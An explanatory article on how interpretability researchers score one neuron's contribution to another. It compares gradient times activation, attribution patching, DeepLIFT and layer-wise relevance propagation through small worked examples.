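# Measuring how much one neuron contributes to another in a deep network

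## What it means for one neuron to contribute to another

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives into one number and passes it on. Researchers who study how a trained network arrives at an output often ask how much one neuron contributed to the activity of another on a particular input. They call this amount an attribution score, a contribution, a relevance or an edge weight, depending on the literature they come from. They compute it in several ways, which can give different numbers.

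### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

In the simplest networks the neurons stand in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. A neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which is a number that the network learned in training. It adds up the products and then adds one more learned number, the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation. A nonlinear function f turns the pre-activation into the activation, and only the activation travels on to later neurons. If the incoming activations are x₁, x₂ and so on, the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the bias k, then

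pre-activation z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + k

activation y = f(z)

A common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the neurons of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, in these terms.

The upstream neuron, which makes the contribution, is called the child, and the downstream neuron, which receives it, is called the parent. Many papers say "source" and "target" instead, and a few swap the meanings of "parent" and "child". The gradient of the parent with respect to a child is the rate at which the parent's activation changes when the child's activation changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. For a ReLU parent, this rate equals the weight connecting the two neurons when the parent's pre-activation is positive, and zero when it is negative.

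Language models use a less tidy layout, the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons. Every block adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector is a running sum of the original token embedding and all earlier outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream as its pre-activation, applies its nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds that activation, multiplied by a vector of output weights, to the stream.

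Two MLP neurons in different layers have no single stored weight between them. The weight of the direct route is the dot product of the child's output weights and the parent's input weights, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. Attention can also carry the child's output to a parent at a later token, and neurons in the layers between can relay it. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer of typical proportions, a neuron has about 100 times as many potential children as the residual stream has dimensions.

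### Why researchers want the number

A list of the neurons that were active on an input does not explain what the network did with that input. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of circuit tracing as identifying which internal features contributed causally to an output and how those features affected one another. The result is a circuit, a small graph whose nodes are neurons or other units and whose edges have weights. Each weight measures how much a child node contributes to a parent node.

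In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues could read many edges directly from the network's weights. For example, a neuron that detects curves has positive weights from earlier detectors of similarly oriented curves and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. But a weight is the same for every input, while a contribution depends on the child's activation on a particular input.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model, finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution scores picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 by hand for their meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". Showing that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin requires evidence that these groups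 are relevant and also evidence about the edges between parent and child neurons, such as evidence that the "Dallas" neurons feed the "Texas" neurons.

Two papers from October 2026 use scores of the same family. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs directly from MLP neurons and uses them to look for neurons related to distress in Gemma 3 27B-it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses attribution scores to list a broad set of candidate neurons in pythia-1b, a small language model, then tests them causally and ends with a circuit of 18 neurons.

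Much of the interest in formulas that need little compute comes from the number of edges to score. When Arora and colleagues compared ways of scoring edges, they kept only the top 1,000 neurons, which still left up to 500,000 candidate edges for each example. Running the network again for every edge would take a great deal of compute.

### Three answers, and the case where they agree

Most methods need a baseline, a reference value against which to compare the child's activation. They then take one of three approaches:

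- **Local linear term.** Multiply the gradient of the parent with respect to the child by the child's activation, or by its change from the baseline.
- **Share of a change.** Measure how far the parent has moved from its value in a reference state, and divide that change among the children, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, do with their method DeepLIFT.
- **Removal.** Replace the child's activation with another value, run the rest of the network again and record what changes; Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains one widely used form of this alongside a gradient-based estimate of it.

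When the parent applies no nonlinear function, all three give the same result. For example, a parent equal to 2a + b − 3 has a value of 2 when its children have activations a = 2 and b = 1. The baseline for both children is zero. The gradient with respect to a is 2, so the local linear term for a is 2 × 2 = 4. At the baseline the parent would be −3, so it has risen by 5, of which 4 comes from 2a and 1 from b. Setting a to zero while b stays at 1 lowers the parent from 2 to −2, a drop of 4. All three methods also agree on b, giving 1.

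The general argument is short. In a weighted sum the gradient with respect to a child is the weight, whatever the activations are. The parent's change from the baseline is a sum of separate terms, one per child, each equal to weight times change in activation. When one child goes back to its baseline, every other term stays the same and cancels in the subtraction. All three answers come to

contribution = weight × (child's activation − child's baseline)

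Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the agreement for five methods with a zero baseline: gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion, which sets one input at a time to zero. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) adds SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. It also lists two exceptions, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, which Ancona and colleagues had left out of their comparison because these methods suit only certain architectures or activation functions. The agreement therefore holds for the three approaches above, but not for every attribution method.

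Even in a linear model, an input's contribution differs from its weight. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts total capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second, because its weight is larger. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would contribute $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000.

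### What the nonlinear function changes

The three measures can disagree even when the parent has only one child. If the parent is ReLU(x − 1) and x = 3, the parent's activation is 2. The gradient is 1, so the local linear term is 1 × 3 = 3, which is more than the parent's activation. Removal gives 2, because setting x to zero reduces the parent to zero. Sharing out the parent's change also gives 2, because the only child is assigned all of it. The local linear term is larger by 1 because it applies the gradient at x = 3 to the whole range from 0 to 3, although the ReLU is flat between x = 0 and x = 1.

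When a parent has two or more children, sharing and removal can also give different results. The children enter the nonlinear function as one sum, so the effect of each may depend on the values of the others. Removing two children together can then change the parent by more or less than the sum of the changes from removing each separately. Ancona and colleagues use this to prove that, in such cases, a method that gives each input a single number can match the separate removals or the joint removal, but not both. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) generalizes the point by separating the effects that inputs have independently from the interaction effects that several inputs produce together. It treats fourteen methods as different rules for allocating these effects. On this analysis, gradient times input treats the network as if it were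 linear.

Gradients are especially unreliable as a measure of contribution where an activation function is flat. A ReLU is flat below zero, and the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh level off at both ends, which is called saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that a ReLU that is not firing can still carry information even though its gradient is zero, and that a very high or low input to a sigmoid can matter a great deal even though the gradient there is close to zero.

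One way to avoid the disagreement is to ask about the parent's pre-activation instead of its activation. In a simple layered network, the pre-activation is a weighted sum of the children, so the agreed answer applies. In a transformer, it is generally not such a sum, because attention, the rescaling of the residual stream before each block, and any MLPs in between are also nonlinear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values on the given input, replace the MLPs with a trained substitute made of sparser units, and score only the direct routes between those units. Each unit's pre-activation is then the sum of its incoming edges, and they write that this linearity makes attribution "a well-defined, principled operation".

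However, graphs of this kind measure contribution more narrowly, because they leave out any influence that one unit has on another by changing where the model attends. A child can also add a lot to a parent's pre-activation while the parent's activation stays at zero, in which case the parent passes nothing to later neurons. It is legitimate to measure contribution to either the pre-activation or the activation, and software may let the user choose. For example, Captum is a widely used attribution library, and its *Neuron Attribution* documentation describes a switch between a neuron's input and its output. The three cases that follow concern contribution to the activation, since that is where the methods differ.

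### Three small cases

Each case below is one parent with two children, small enough to work out by hand.

| Case | Parent | Children's activations | Parent's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (threshold) | ReLU(2a + b − 3) | a = 2, b = 1 | 2 |
| B (inhibition) | ReLU(2a − 3c) | a = 2, c = 2 | 0 |
| C (redundancy) | a + b, clipped to lie between 0 and 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | 1 |

Case A is the linear example from above with a ReLU applied to its output. The bias of −3 acts as a threshold, so the parent's activation stays at zero until the weighted input exceeds 3. Here the weighted input is 5, so the parent's activation is 2.

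In case B, child a adds 4 to the parent's pre-activation and child c subtracts 6. The ReLU turns the resulting −2 into zero, so the parent is inactive even though both of its children are active.

The two children in case C are redundant. Their sum is 2, but the parent is clipped at 1, and either child alone would bring it to 1. The clipping roughly approximates saturation in functions such as the sigmoid.

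Unless stated otherwise, the baseline is zero for every child. Zero is the default in Captum, and Ancona and colleagues call it the canonical choice, though they also call it arbitrary. When both children are zero, the parent is also zero in all three cases, so its change from the baseline equals its activation, which is 2 in case A, 0 in case B and 1 in case C.

A contribution is positive if the child's presence raises the parent's activation and negative if the child's presence lowers it. When contribution is measured by removing the child, it is the parent's activation with the child in place minus its activation with the child removed. Some papers instead report the change that follows the removal, which has the opposite sign.

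The sign of a contribution matches the sign of the weight only when the child's activation is positive. An active ReLU always has a positive activation, but many recent language models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is a product of two terms and can be well below zero. A negative activation times a positive weight lowers the parent's pre-activation. Signs also matter for grouping neurons. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues often saw neurons that depended on the same parts of the input but pushed the output in opposite directions. They designed their grouping method to keep such neurons apart, because a group that mixed them would have a weaker effect when researchers tried to steer the model with it.

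## Scoring by weight, activation and gradient

The local linear method uses the trained network unchanged, so it does not require training a second model. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradients of one parent with respect to all its children in a single backward pass, so researchers do not have to choose in advance which children to test.

Alternatives to gradient scoring take more computation. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) say that intervening on a network takes about one run per edge, and that methods built on a sparser replacement need extra training for every model. Arora and colleagues also criticize trained replacements for copying the original imperfectly, which leaves part of the computation in error terms that nobody can interpret. With gradients, the computation grows with the number of parents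 rather than edges, so their comparison of edge scores needs only about 1,000 backward passes per example.

### Why activation alone is not a contribution

Ranking the children by their activations alone, without the gradient, would take even less computation. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from neuroscience to explain what this leaves out. A unit's receptive field is what it responds to, and its projective field is its downstream effect. An activation reflects only the receptive field, while a contribution depends on both.

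They compared the two on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 images. The ReLUs in this network keep every activation at zero or above, but a contribution to the score of the predicted class can be negative, so a highly active unit may be pushing the prediction down. Contributions were also concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, at every layer examined. (A channel is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image.)

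Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of channels that act together, once using contributions and once using activations. For each image class, they took the group that correlated best with the class and ablated its leading channels. Destroying recognition of the class took fewer ablations with the groups found from contributions. In the deeper half of a vision transformer, ablating groups found from residual-stream activations even hurt other classes more than the intended one.

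This is good evidence that a score needs a downstream factor, but weaker evidence that the local gradient is the right one. The main experiments used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between a baseline and the input. Melander and colleagues describe activation times gradient as prone to noise. They also measured contributions to the network's output, not to a hidden parent.

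Activation alone is more useful for finding children that do not matter. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) scores neurons by combining activation and gradient, to delete the least useful ones. Among the lowest-scoring 10% of neurons in an image network, activation tracked the combined score much more closely than gradient did. This is expected with a zero baseline, because setting a child's activation to zero changes little if it is already near zero, whatever the child's weight.

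### Weight times activation

At the pre-activation of a parent in a simple layered network, all three approaches give the same answer. With a zero baseline it is weight times activation:

score of child i = wᵢ × xᵢ

No approximation enters at this stage, whatever nonlinear function comes next.

The children score 4 and 1 in case A, 4 and −6 in case B, and 1 and 1 in case C.

The same scores can be wrong when read as contributions to the parent's activation. In case B the parent is silent, so neither child has added anything to what later neurons receive. In case C the scores add up to 2, but the parent's activation is 1. Weight times activation gives exact contributions to the parent's activation only if the parent's activation function has a slope of 1 everywhere between the two states being compared.

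The pre-activation is still often preferable because its scores explain why the parent is silent in case B, and redundant children keep their full scores. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a sigmoid output fed by the sum of two inputs. When one input is 100 and the other is zero, the first contributes 0.5 to the output. When both are 100, each contributes only 0.25, because one input alone brings the output close to its maximum. At the pre-activation, each active input contributes 100 in either case, so they recommend measuring there to avoid the dilution. Measuring what the parent passed on to the rest of the network still requires the activation.

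### The pre-activation of a transformer neuron

A transformer neuron reads the residual stream, so it has children in all the earlier layers. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) write the neuron's pre-activation as a sum over everything that has been added to the stream.

The residual stream at a token is a sum of vectors. Each earlier neuron s adds its activation cₛ times its output vector uₛ. Attention outputs are also sums, with one number times one vector for each dimension, and the token embedding has a coefficient of 1.

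Second, the model normalises the stream before passing it to the MLP. LayerNorm, the common version, subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation, Z. Subtracting the mean is linear, so one can apply it to each output vector separately. One can also fold the learned scaling that follows into the parent's input weights w.

Third, the parent takes the dot product of w with the result. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, which gives

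z = Σₛ cₛ (w · uₛ) / Z + bias

Each child's score is therefore its activation times the virtual weight between the two neurons, divided by Z. One forward pass gives every cₛ and Z. The dot products depend only on the weights, so researchers can compute them once and reuse them for every input. Chen and colleagues divide each part by the full stream's standard deviation in the same way. They also apply the idea to attention. If the query (the vector used to search for other tokens) stays fixed, the score that determines where a head attends is also a sum over earlier components.

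The equation gives the exact pre-activation on a given input, where Z is a fixed number, but it does not exactly predict the effect of removing a child, because removal also changes Z. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, child p adds (3, 0) and child q adds (0, 4). The parent reads only the first dimension, with a weight of 1, and the model divides by the root mean square of the entries, as many recent models do. Then Z is about 3.54 and the pre-activation is 3 / 3.54, or about 0.85. Child q has a score of zero because the parent does not read its dimension, yet removing q lowers Z to about 2.12 and raises the pre-activation to about 1.41.

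Letting the gradient run through the normalisation includes this effect, but it makes the gradient-times-activation scores of everything in the stream sum to zero. This happens because doubling the whole stream also doubles Z and leaves the result unchanged, so, as Nanda notes, the derivative of the normalisation along the stream's own direction is zero. In the example, p gets 0.54 and q gets −0.54, although the pre-activation is 0.85.

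Holding Z fixed is therefore the usual choice. Nanda considers it principled if the model does not use the normalisation to compute anything meaningful, which was an open question when he wrote. For a single neuron, the error should normally be small. A real stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and many contributors, so one neuron's output is usually a small part of it and nearly at right angles to the rest. The error matters more when researchers score a whole layer at once.

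The sum includes only direct paths from child to parent at a single token. If a child's output reaches the parent through an attention head or another MLP neuron, the sum counts that effect as the contribution of the last component before the parent, not of the child.

### Gradient times activation

To score a contribution to the parent's activation, one can replace the weight with the gradient. The justification is a first-order Taylor approximation, which extends the tangent line at the present activation all the way down to zero. If y is the parent's activation and x the child's, then

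y(x = 0) ≈ y(x) − x × ∂y/∂x

so the estimated loss from removing the child is x × ∂y/∂x. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) derives the same formula for the effect of masking one activation on a network's loss. It then takes the absolute value, which suits pruning but throws away the difference between a child that excites and one that inhibits.

For a parent y = f(z) that reads its children directly, the chain rule gives ∂y/∂x = w × f′(z), where f′(z) is the slope of the nonlinear function at the current pre-activation. The score is then

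w × x × f′(z)

Gradient times activation equals weight times activation multiplied by the slope of the parent's activation function. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 when the parent is active, so the two scores are equal, and 0 when the parent is inactive, so gradient times activation is 0. Starting the backward pass from the parent's pre-activation instead removes the slope and leaves weight times activation.

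| Case | Parent's activation | Weight × activation | Sum | Gradient × activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (threshold) | 2 | a: 4, b: 1 | 5 | a: 4, b: 1 | 5 |
| B (inhibition) | 0 | a: 4, c: −6 | −2 | a: 0, c: 0 | 0 |
| C (redundancy) | 1 | a: 1, b: 1 | 2 | a: 0, b: 0 | 0 |

The scores in case A sum to 5, although the parent's activation is 2. The difference is the bias of −3, which belongs to neither child. The score for b correctly predicts the effect of removing b, which lowers the parent from 2 to 1. The score for a is too large. The parent reaches 0 when a has fallen from 2 to 1, and lowering a further changes nothing, but the score is based on the tangent line, which continues below zero to −2.

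For ReLUs and other piecewise linear functions, gradient times activation exactly predicts the effect of removing a child if the parent stays on the same linear piece. For a smooth function, the error is ½ × f″ × (w × x)², where the curvature f″ is taken at some point between the parent's pre-activations with and without the child. Halving a child's weighted input therefore cuts the error to about a quarter if the curvature is similar, so the estimate works better for parents with many children that each contribute little than for parents with a few dominant ones.

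In case B, the parent would have an activation of 4 if c were absent, so a score of zero for c fails to show that c strongly inhibits the parent. In case C, removing either child alone leaves the parent at 1, so their scores of zero are correct for single removals, but they don't show that the parent would fall to 0 without both.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the first kind of failure with a small network whose two inputs are both −1. Changing both inputs from 0 to −1 lowers a hidden ReLU's activation from 2 to 0 and the network's output from 0.5 to 0.1, but the gradient with respect to each input is zero at −1. Saturated sigmoids cause nearly the same problem.

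When parent and child are several layers apart, an ordinary gradient also includes every indirect route between them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) multiplies an upstream unit's activation by a gradient, but restricts gradient flow in the backward pass so that only direct effects count. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* blocks gradients through other MLPs when it scores a neuron, but notes that neither blocking them nor leaving them open is clearly unbiased. Blocking them gives too little weight to neurons that act through later MLPs. Leaving them open can count the same effect twice, once for an upstream neuron and again for the downstream neuron that passes it on.

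### Attribution patching

Zero is often an odd value to compare with. Activation patching uses the child's value on a second, chosen input, and attribution patching estimates its result with the same tangent line. Let x be the child's activation in the run that receives the patch, and x′ its activation in the other run. Then

change in y ≈ (x′ − x) × ∂y/∂x

with the gradient computed in the receiving run. Setting x′ to zero gives gradient times activation with the opposite sign, because the formula measures the change that follows the replacement.

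The procedure takes a forward pass on each input and one backward pass from the quantity of interest, which can be a single neuron's activation. Scoring each child then takes one subtraction and one multiplication. Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1,200 attention heads, on a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching every head at every token would take 120,000 runs, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster. The model has 256 times as many MLP neurons as heads, so the speedup for neurons is 256 times larger.

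The estimate is linear, so the score of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' scores. Scores from different layers do not add up this way, because part of an earlier neuron's effect may pass through a later neuron.

The estimate is exact under the same condition as before, that the parent stays on one straight piece as the child moves from x to x′. Otherwise, the direction of the patch matters. Suppose that in case A a second input gives a = 0.5 and leaves b at 1, so the parent is silent. Moving a from 2 to 0.5 in the original run lowers the parent by 2, but attribution patching predicts a fall of 3, because the gradient is 2 and the child moves by 1.5. Moving a from 0.5 to 2 in the second run raises the parent by 2, but attribution patching predicts no change, because the gradient there is zero.

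Nanda regards an overestimate like the first as tolerable in an exploratory tool, since researchers can check the top candidates with activation patching. A false zero is worse, because nobody will check that child. He also argues that activation patching shares some of the approximation's failures. For example, if the parent responds only when two children change together, patching either one alone also has no effect. In his tests on GPT-2 small, the approximation was good for the outputs of most single components but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer.

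Using a second input also changes what the score measures. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* describes the zero-baseline score as an estimate of a neuron's contribution on the base input, and the two-run score as an estimate of the effect of replacing its activation. If two prompts differ only in a name, a neuron that responds equally to both has a two-run score of zero, but it can score highly against a zero baseline. The zero baseline also takes less compute and memory, since it needs no second forward pass and no stored activations from one.

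### Parents with two multiplied inputs

So far each parent has had one pre-activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the gated neurons of models such as Llama, OLMo and Gemma, which have two. The neuron reads the stream with two sets of weights, obtaining a gate value g and a linear value u, and its activation is

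y = Swish(g) × u

Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU, close to g when g is large and positive and close to zero when g is very negative. (Gemma uses a similar curve called GELU.)

Weight times activation now gives each child two scores, one for g and one for u. Each set of scores is exact for its own sum, but neither covers the neuron as a whole. Knittel and Pfister avoid this problem in their main analysis by treating the gate as the parent. For the children, they use the full product because it scales the vector added to the stream.

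When a neuron's children are scored by gradient times activation, the scores add up to more than the neuron's activation. Suppose the gate is open, so that Swish(g) is practically equal to g, and a single child with an activation of 3 feeds both branches with a weight of 1. The parent's activation is 3 × 3 = 9, but the gradient is 6, so the child's score is 6 × 3 = 18. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores sum to exactly twice the neuron's activation when the sigmoid factor inside Swish is held constant and there are no biases. Each further gated MLP on a route doubles the score again. *MambaLRP* (2024) finds the same "spurious doubling" in Mamba, a language-model architecture that also multiplies two branches.

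Both papers halve the gradient through the product. *MambaLRP* does this by treating half of the output as a constant. In the example, halving the gradient gives 9, which equals both the parent's activation and the effect of removing the child.

However, halving does not always improve the estimate of the effect of removing a child. Suppose child a = 2 feeds only the gate and child b = 3 feeds only the linear branch, so the parent is 2 × 3 = 6. Removing either child reduces the parent to zero, so the plain scores of 6 and 6 are each correct, although they sum to 12. The halved scores of 3 and 3 sum to 6, but each is half the effect of removing that child. If a child adds p to the gate and q to the linear branch, its plain score exceeds the effect of removing it by p × q. This excess is tiny when the child supplies only a small part of both branches, so the plain score is then close to the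 true effect and the halved score is about half of it.

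## Sharing out a change from a reference: DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

A tangent line describes a parent only near its present state, so gradient times activation gives zero when the parent is saturated and too large a number when the parent has a threshold. The alternative is to measure how far the parent has moved from a reference state and divide that total among the children. DeepLIFT divides the parent's change from its value on a reference input, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the parent's activation. Both send the shares through the network in a single backward pass, using a simple local rule at each layer.

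### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT begins with a reference input, such as a blank image. A forward pass on it gives every neuron a reference activation. Let Δx be a child's activation minus its reference activation, and Δy the same difference for the parent. Shrikumar and colleagues write the contribution of neuron x to neuron y as C(x, y) and require that

C(x₁, y) + C(x₂, y) + … = Δy

They call this summation to delta, which is another name for completeness. It holds for any set of children that is sufficient to compute the parent and has no redundant members. In a simple layered network, the layer just below the parent is such a set. Neurons added from the next layer down would be redundant, since their influence already reaches the parent through that set.

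Many divisions satisfy this equation, including one that gives everything to a single child, so DeepLIFT also needs rules. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, state them in terms of multipliers:

m(x, y) = C(x, y) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a gradient, but it describes a finite change instead of a very small one. Multipliers also obey a chain rule. To get from x to a more distant neuron t, one multiplies along each route and adds up the routes:

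m(x, t) = Σ m(x, y) × m(y, t), summed over the neurons y in between

Backpropagation can therefore compute multipliers between any two neurons, including two hidden ones.

Two local rules cover an ordinary neuron. In a weighted sum, each child's multiplier is its weight. The nonlinear function has only one input, the pre-activation z, so the whole of Δy must come from Δz and the multiplier is Δy / Δz. This second step is the Rescale rule. Together they give

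C(xᵢ, y) = wᵢ × Δxᵢ × Δy / Δz

If Δz is close to zero, the gradient can replace the ratio. The bias gets no share, because it is the same in both runs and cancels out of Δz.

In case A, the pre-activation rises from −3 to 2 and the parent from 0 to 2, so the ratio of the parent's change to the pre-activation's change is 2 / 5 = 0.4. Child a gets 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and child b gets 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the parent feeds a later neuron with a weight of 3, the chain rule gives 4.8 for child a and 1.2 for child b, which add up to the later neuron's change of 6. In case B, the parent is at zero in both states, so both children get zero. In case C, the pre-activation rises by 2 and the parent by 1, so each child gets 0.5.

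These numbers are shares of a total and do not predict the effect of removing one child. That effect is 2 or 1 in case A, depending on which child is removed, and zero for either child in case C.

### What the reference fixes

The small network from the previous section, with two inputs of −1 and an inactive ReLU, has gradients of zero although its output fell from 0.5 to 0.1. DeepLIFT assigns a third of that fall to one input and two thirds to the other, which gives contributions of about −0.13 and −0.27.

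Thresholds cause a different problem for gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10 and a single input with a weight of 1. When the input is just below 10, gradient times activation gives the input a score of zero. When the input is just above 10, its score jumps to slightly more than 10 and the bias gets −10, even though the ReLU's activation has barely changed. The DeepLIFT score instead rises smoothly from zero along with the ReLU's activation.

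They saw the practical effect in a network they trained on simulated DNA sequences, each 200 letters long. The network had to recognise motifs, which are short patterns that particular proteins bind to. Scores from gradient times input jumped at a certain match strength and differed little among stronger matches. Some weak matches also got very high scores. DeepLIFT scores rose more gradually as matches became stronger.

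On handwritten digits, however, gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, which also handles saturation and thresholds. Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that saturation and threshold problems are probably uncommon in that network. A reference therefore helps more when neurons often saturate or cross thresholds. Both experiments scored inputs by their contribution to the output, so they give only indirect evidence about how much one hidden neuron contributes to another.

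### Children that cancel: the RevealCancel rule

Rescale gives zero to both children in case B even though a pushes the parent up and c holds it down. The same weakness appears when a network computes the smaller of two numbers, which it can do as

min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q)

With p = 3, q = 2 and a reference of zero, the ReLU's activation is 1. Rescale gives p a contribution of 3 to the ReLU and q a contribution of −2. Subtracting these from the direct contributions, which are 3 for p and 0 for q, leaves p with 3 − 3 = 0 and q with 0 − (−2) = 2. Rescale therefore attributes the whole output to q, the smaller input, even though the output depends on both.

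The 2017 version of DeepLIFT adds the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It separates the children's weighted changes into a positive total P and a negative total N. The parent starts at its reference pre-activation z₀, and one can add P and N in either order. The rule averages the effect of each total over the two orders:

positive share = ½ [f(z₀ + P) − f(z₀)] + ½ [f(z₀ + N + P) − f(z₀ + N)]

negative share = ½ [f(z₀ + N) − f(z₀)] + ½ [f(z₀ + P + N) − f(z₀ + P)]

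In case B, z₀ = 0, P = 4 and N = −6. Adding P first raises the parent from 0 to 4, and adding it after N leaves the parent at 0, so a gets the average, 2. Adding N first has no effect, and adding it after P lowers the parent from 4 to 0, so c gets the average, −2. The scores still sum to zero, but they show that c inhibits the parent. In the smaller-number example, p and q each get 1.

Averaging over orders is the idea behind Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. RevealCancel limits the computation by using only two players, the positive group and the negative group. It then divides each group's share among its members in proportion to their weighted changes. Cases A and C have no negative changes, so their scores are the same as under Rescale.

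In the DNA experiment, one task was to detect two motifs together. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale occasionally failed to show that one of the motifs mattered. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in every layer gave noisier scores than using it there with Rescale in the convolutional layers. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the input to a silent motif detector may be only noise, in which case all its children should score zero. On the digits, however, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. The same question about noise arises in case B. A score of −2 for c is informative if a would otherwise have carried a real signal and misleading if a's activation was noise, and we cannot tell which from the activations alone.

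### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP is a year older than DeepLIFT and needs no reference input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. The target neuron starts with a relevance equal to its own activation. Each neuron then divides its relevance among its children, and a child's relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from its parents. Ideally, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property Bach and colleagues call conservation.

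Conservation does not determine the shares. Suppose two children contribute 4 and −3 to a parent whose activation is 1. Dividing the 1 according to absolute size would give them 4/7 and 3/7. The total would be right, but the child that holds the parent down would get positive relevance. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample and propose a rule that keeps the signs. If a parent has pre-activation z and relevance R, then

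relevance passed to child i = (wᵢ × xᵢ / z) × R

The children in the example get 4 and −3. The activation function affects the result only through R.

The pre-activation z includes the bias k, so the children together receive R × (1 − k / z), and the bias receives the remaining R × k / z. In case A, where R = 2, z = 2 and k = −3, the children receive 4 and 1, a total of 5, and the bias receives −3.

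If z is close to zero, the fraction can become extremely large. The epsilon version of the rule adds a small number ε, with the same sign as z, to the denominator. For example, if two children contribute 10 and −9.9, z is 0.1. If the relevance is also 0.1, the basic rule gives the children 10 and −9.9. An ε of 0.1 doubles the denominator, so they get 5 and −4.95. These add up to 0.05, so half the relevance is lost, and with a very large ε nearly all of it would be.

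Bach and colleagues also describe a rule that divides relevance separately among positive and negative inputs, with adjustable weights α and β that sum to 1. For inputs of 4 and −3 and a relevance of 1, weights of ½ and ½ give both children 0.5, so the inhibitor again gets a positive score. Weights of 2 and −1 give the children scores of 2 and −1, so the inhibitor's score is negative. No choice of weights helps in case B, because the parent has no relevance to divide. RevealCancel can find the inhibition there because it also evaluates the parent in states other than the present one.

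### When LRP is gradient times activation

Shrikumar and colleagues prove that, in a network of ReLUs, the basic LRP rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation when ε is zero and the denominator includes the bias.

Take a child i, an active neuron j above it and an active target k above that. For an active ReLU, the pre-activation equals the activation, so the relevance that reaches i along this route is

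(xᵢ × wᵢⱼ / xⱼ) × (xⱼ × wⱼₖ / xₖ) × Rₖ

The activation xⱼ cancels, and so do the target's relevance Rₖ and its activation xₖ, which are equal, leaving xᵢ × wᵢⱼ × wⱼₖ. The product of the weights is the gradient along the route. An inactive neuron has zero relevance and zero gradient, so it contributes nothing under either method. Summing over the routes gives the child's activation times the full gradient, and the same argument works for any number of layers.

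Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for piecewise linear activations in general, but the proof also requires each straight piece to lie on a line through the origin, so that output divided by input equals the slope. Both pieces of a ReLU meet this condition, but the flat top of the function in case C does not. There, LRP gives each child 0.5, while gradient times activation gives zero.

Ancona and colleagues put the methods into a common form, which makes the differences easy to see. For a parent that reads its children directly, with a zero baseline for the children, every score equals weight times activation times a factor for the nonlinear function:

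| Method | Factor | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | slope at z | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP | f(z) / z | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | Δy / Δz | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

They prove that LRP and Rescale agree if the network has no biases, the reference is zero and the activation function passes through the origin. Cases B and C meet these conditions, but case A doesn't because it has a bias of −3.

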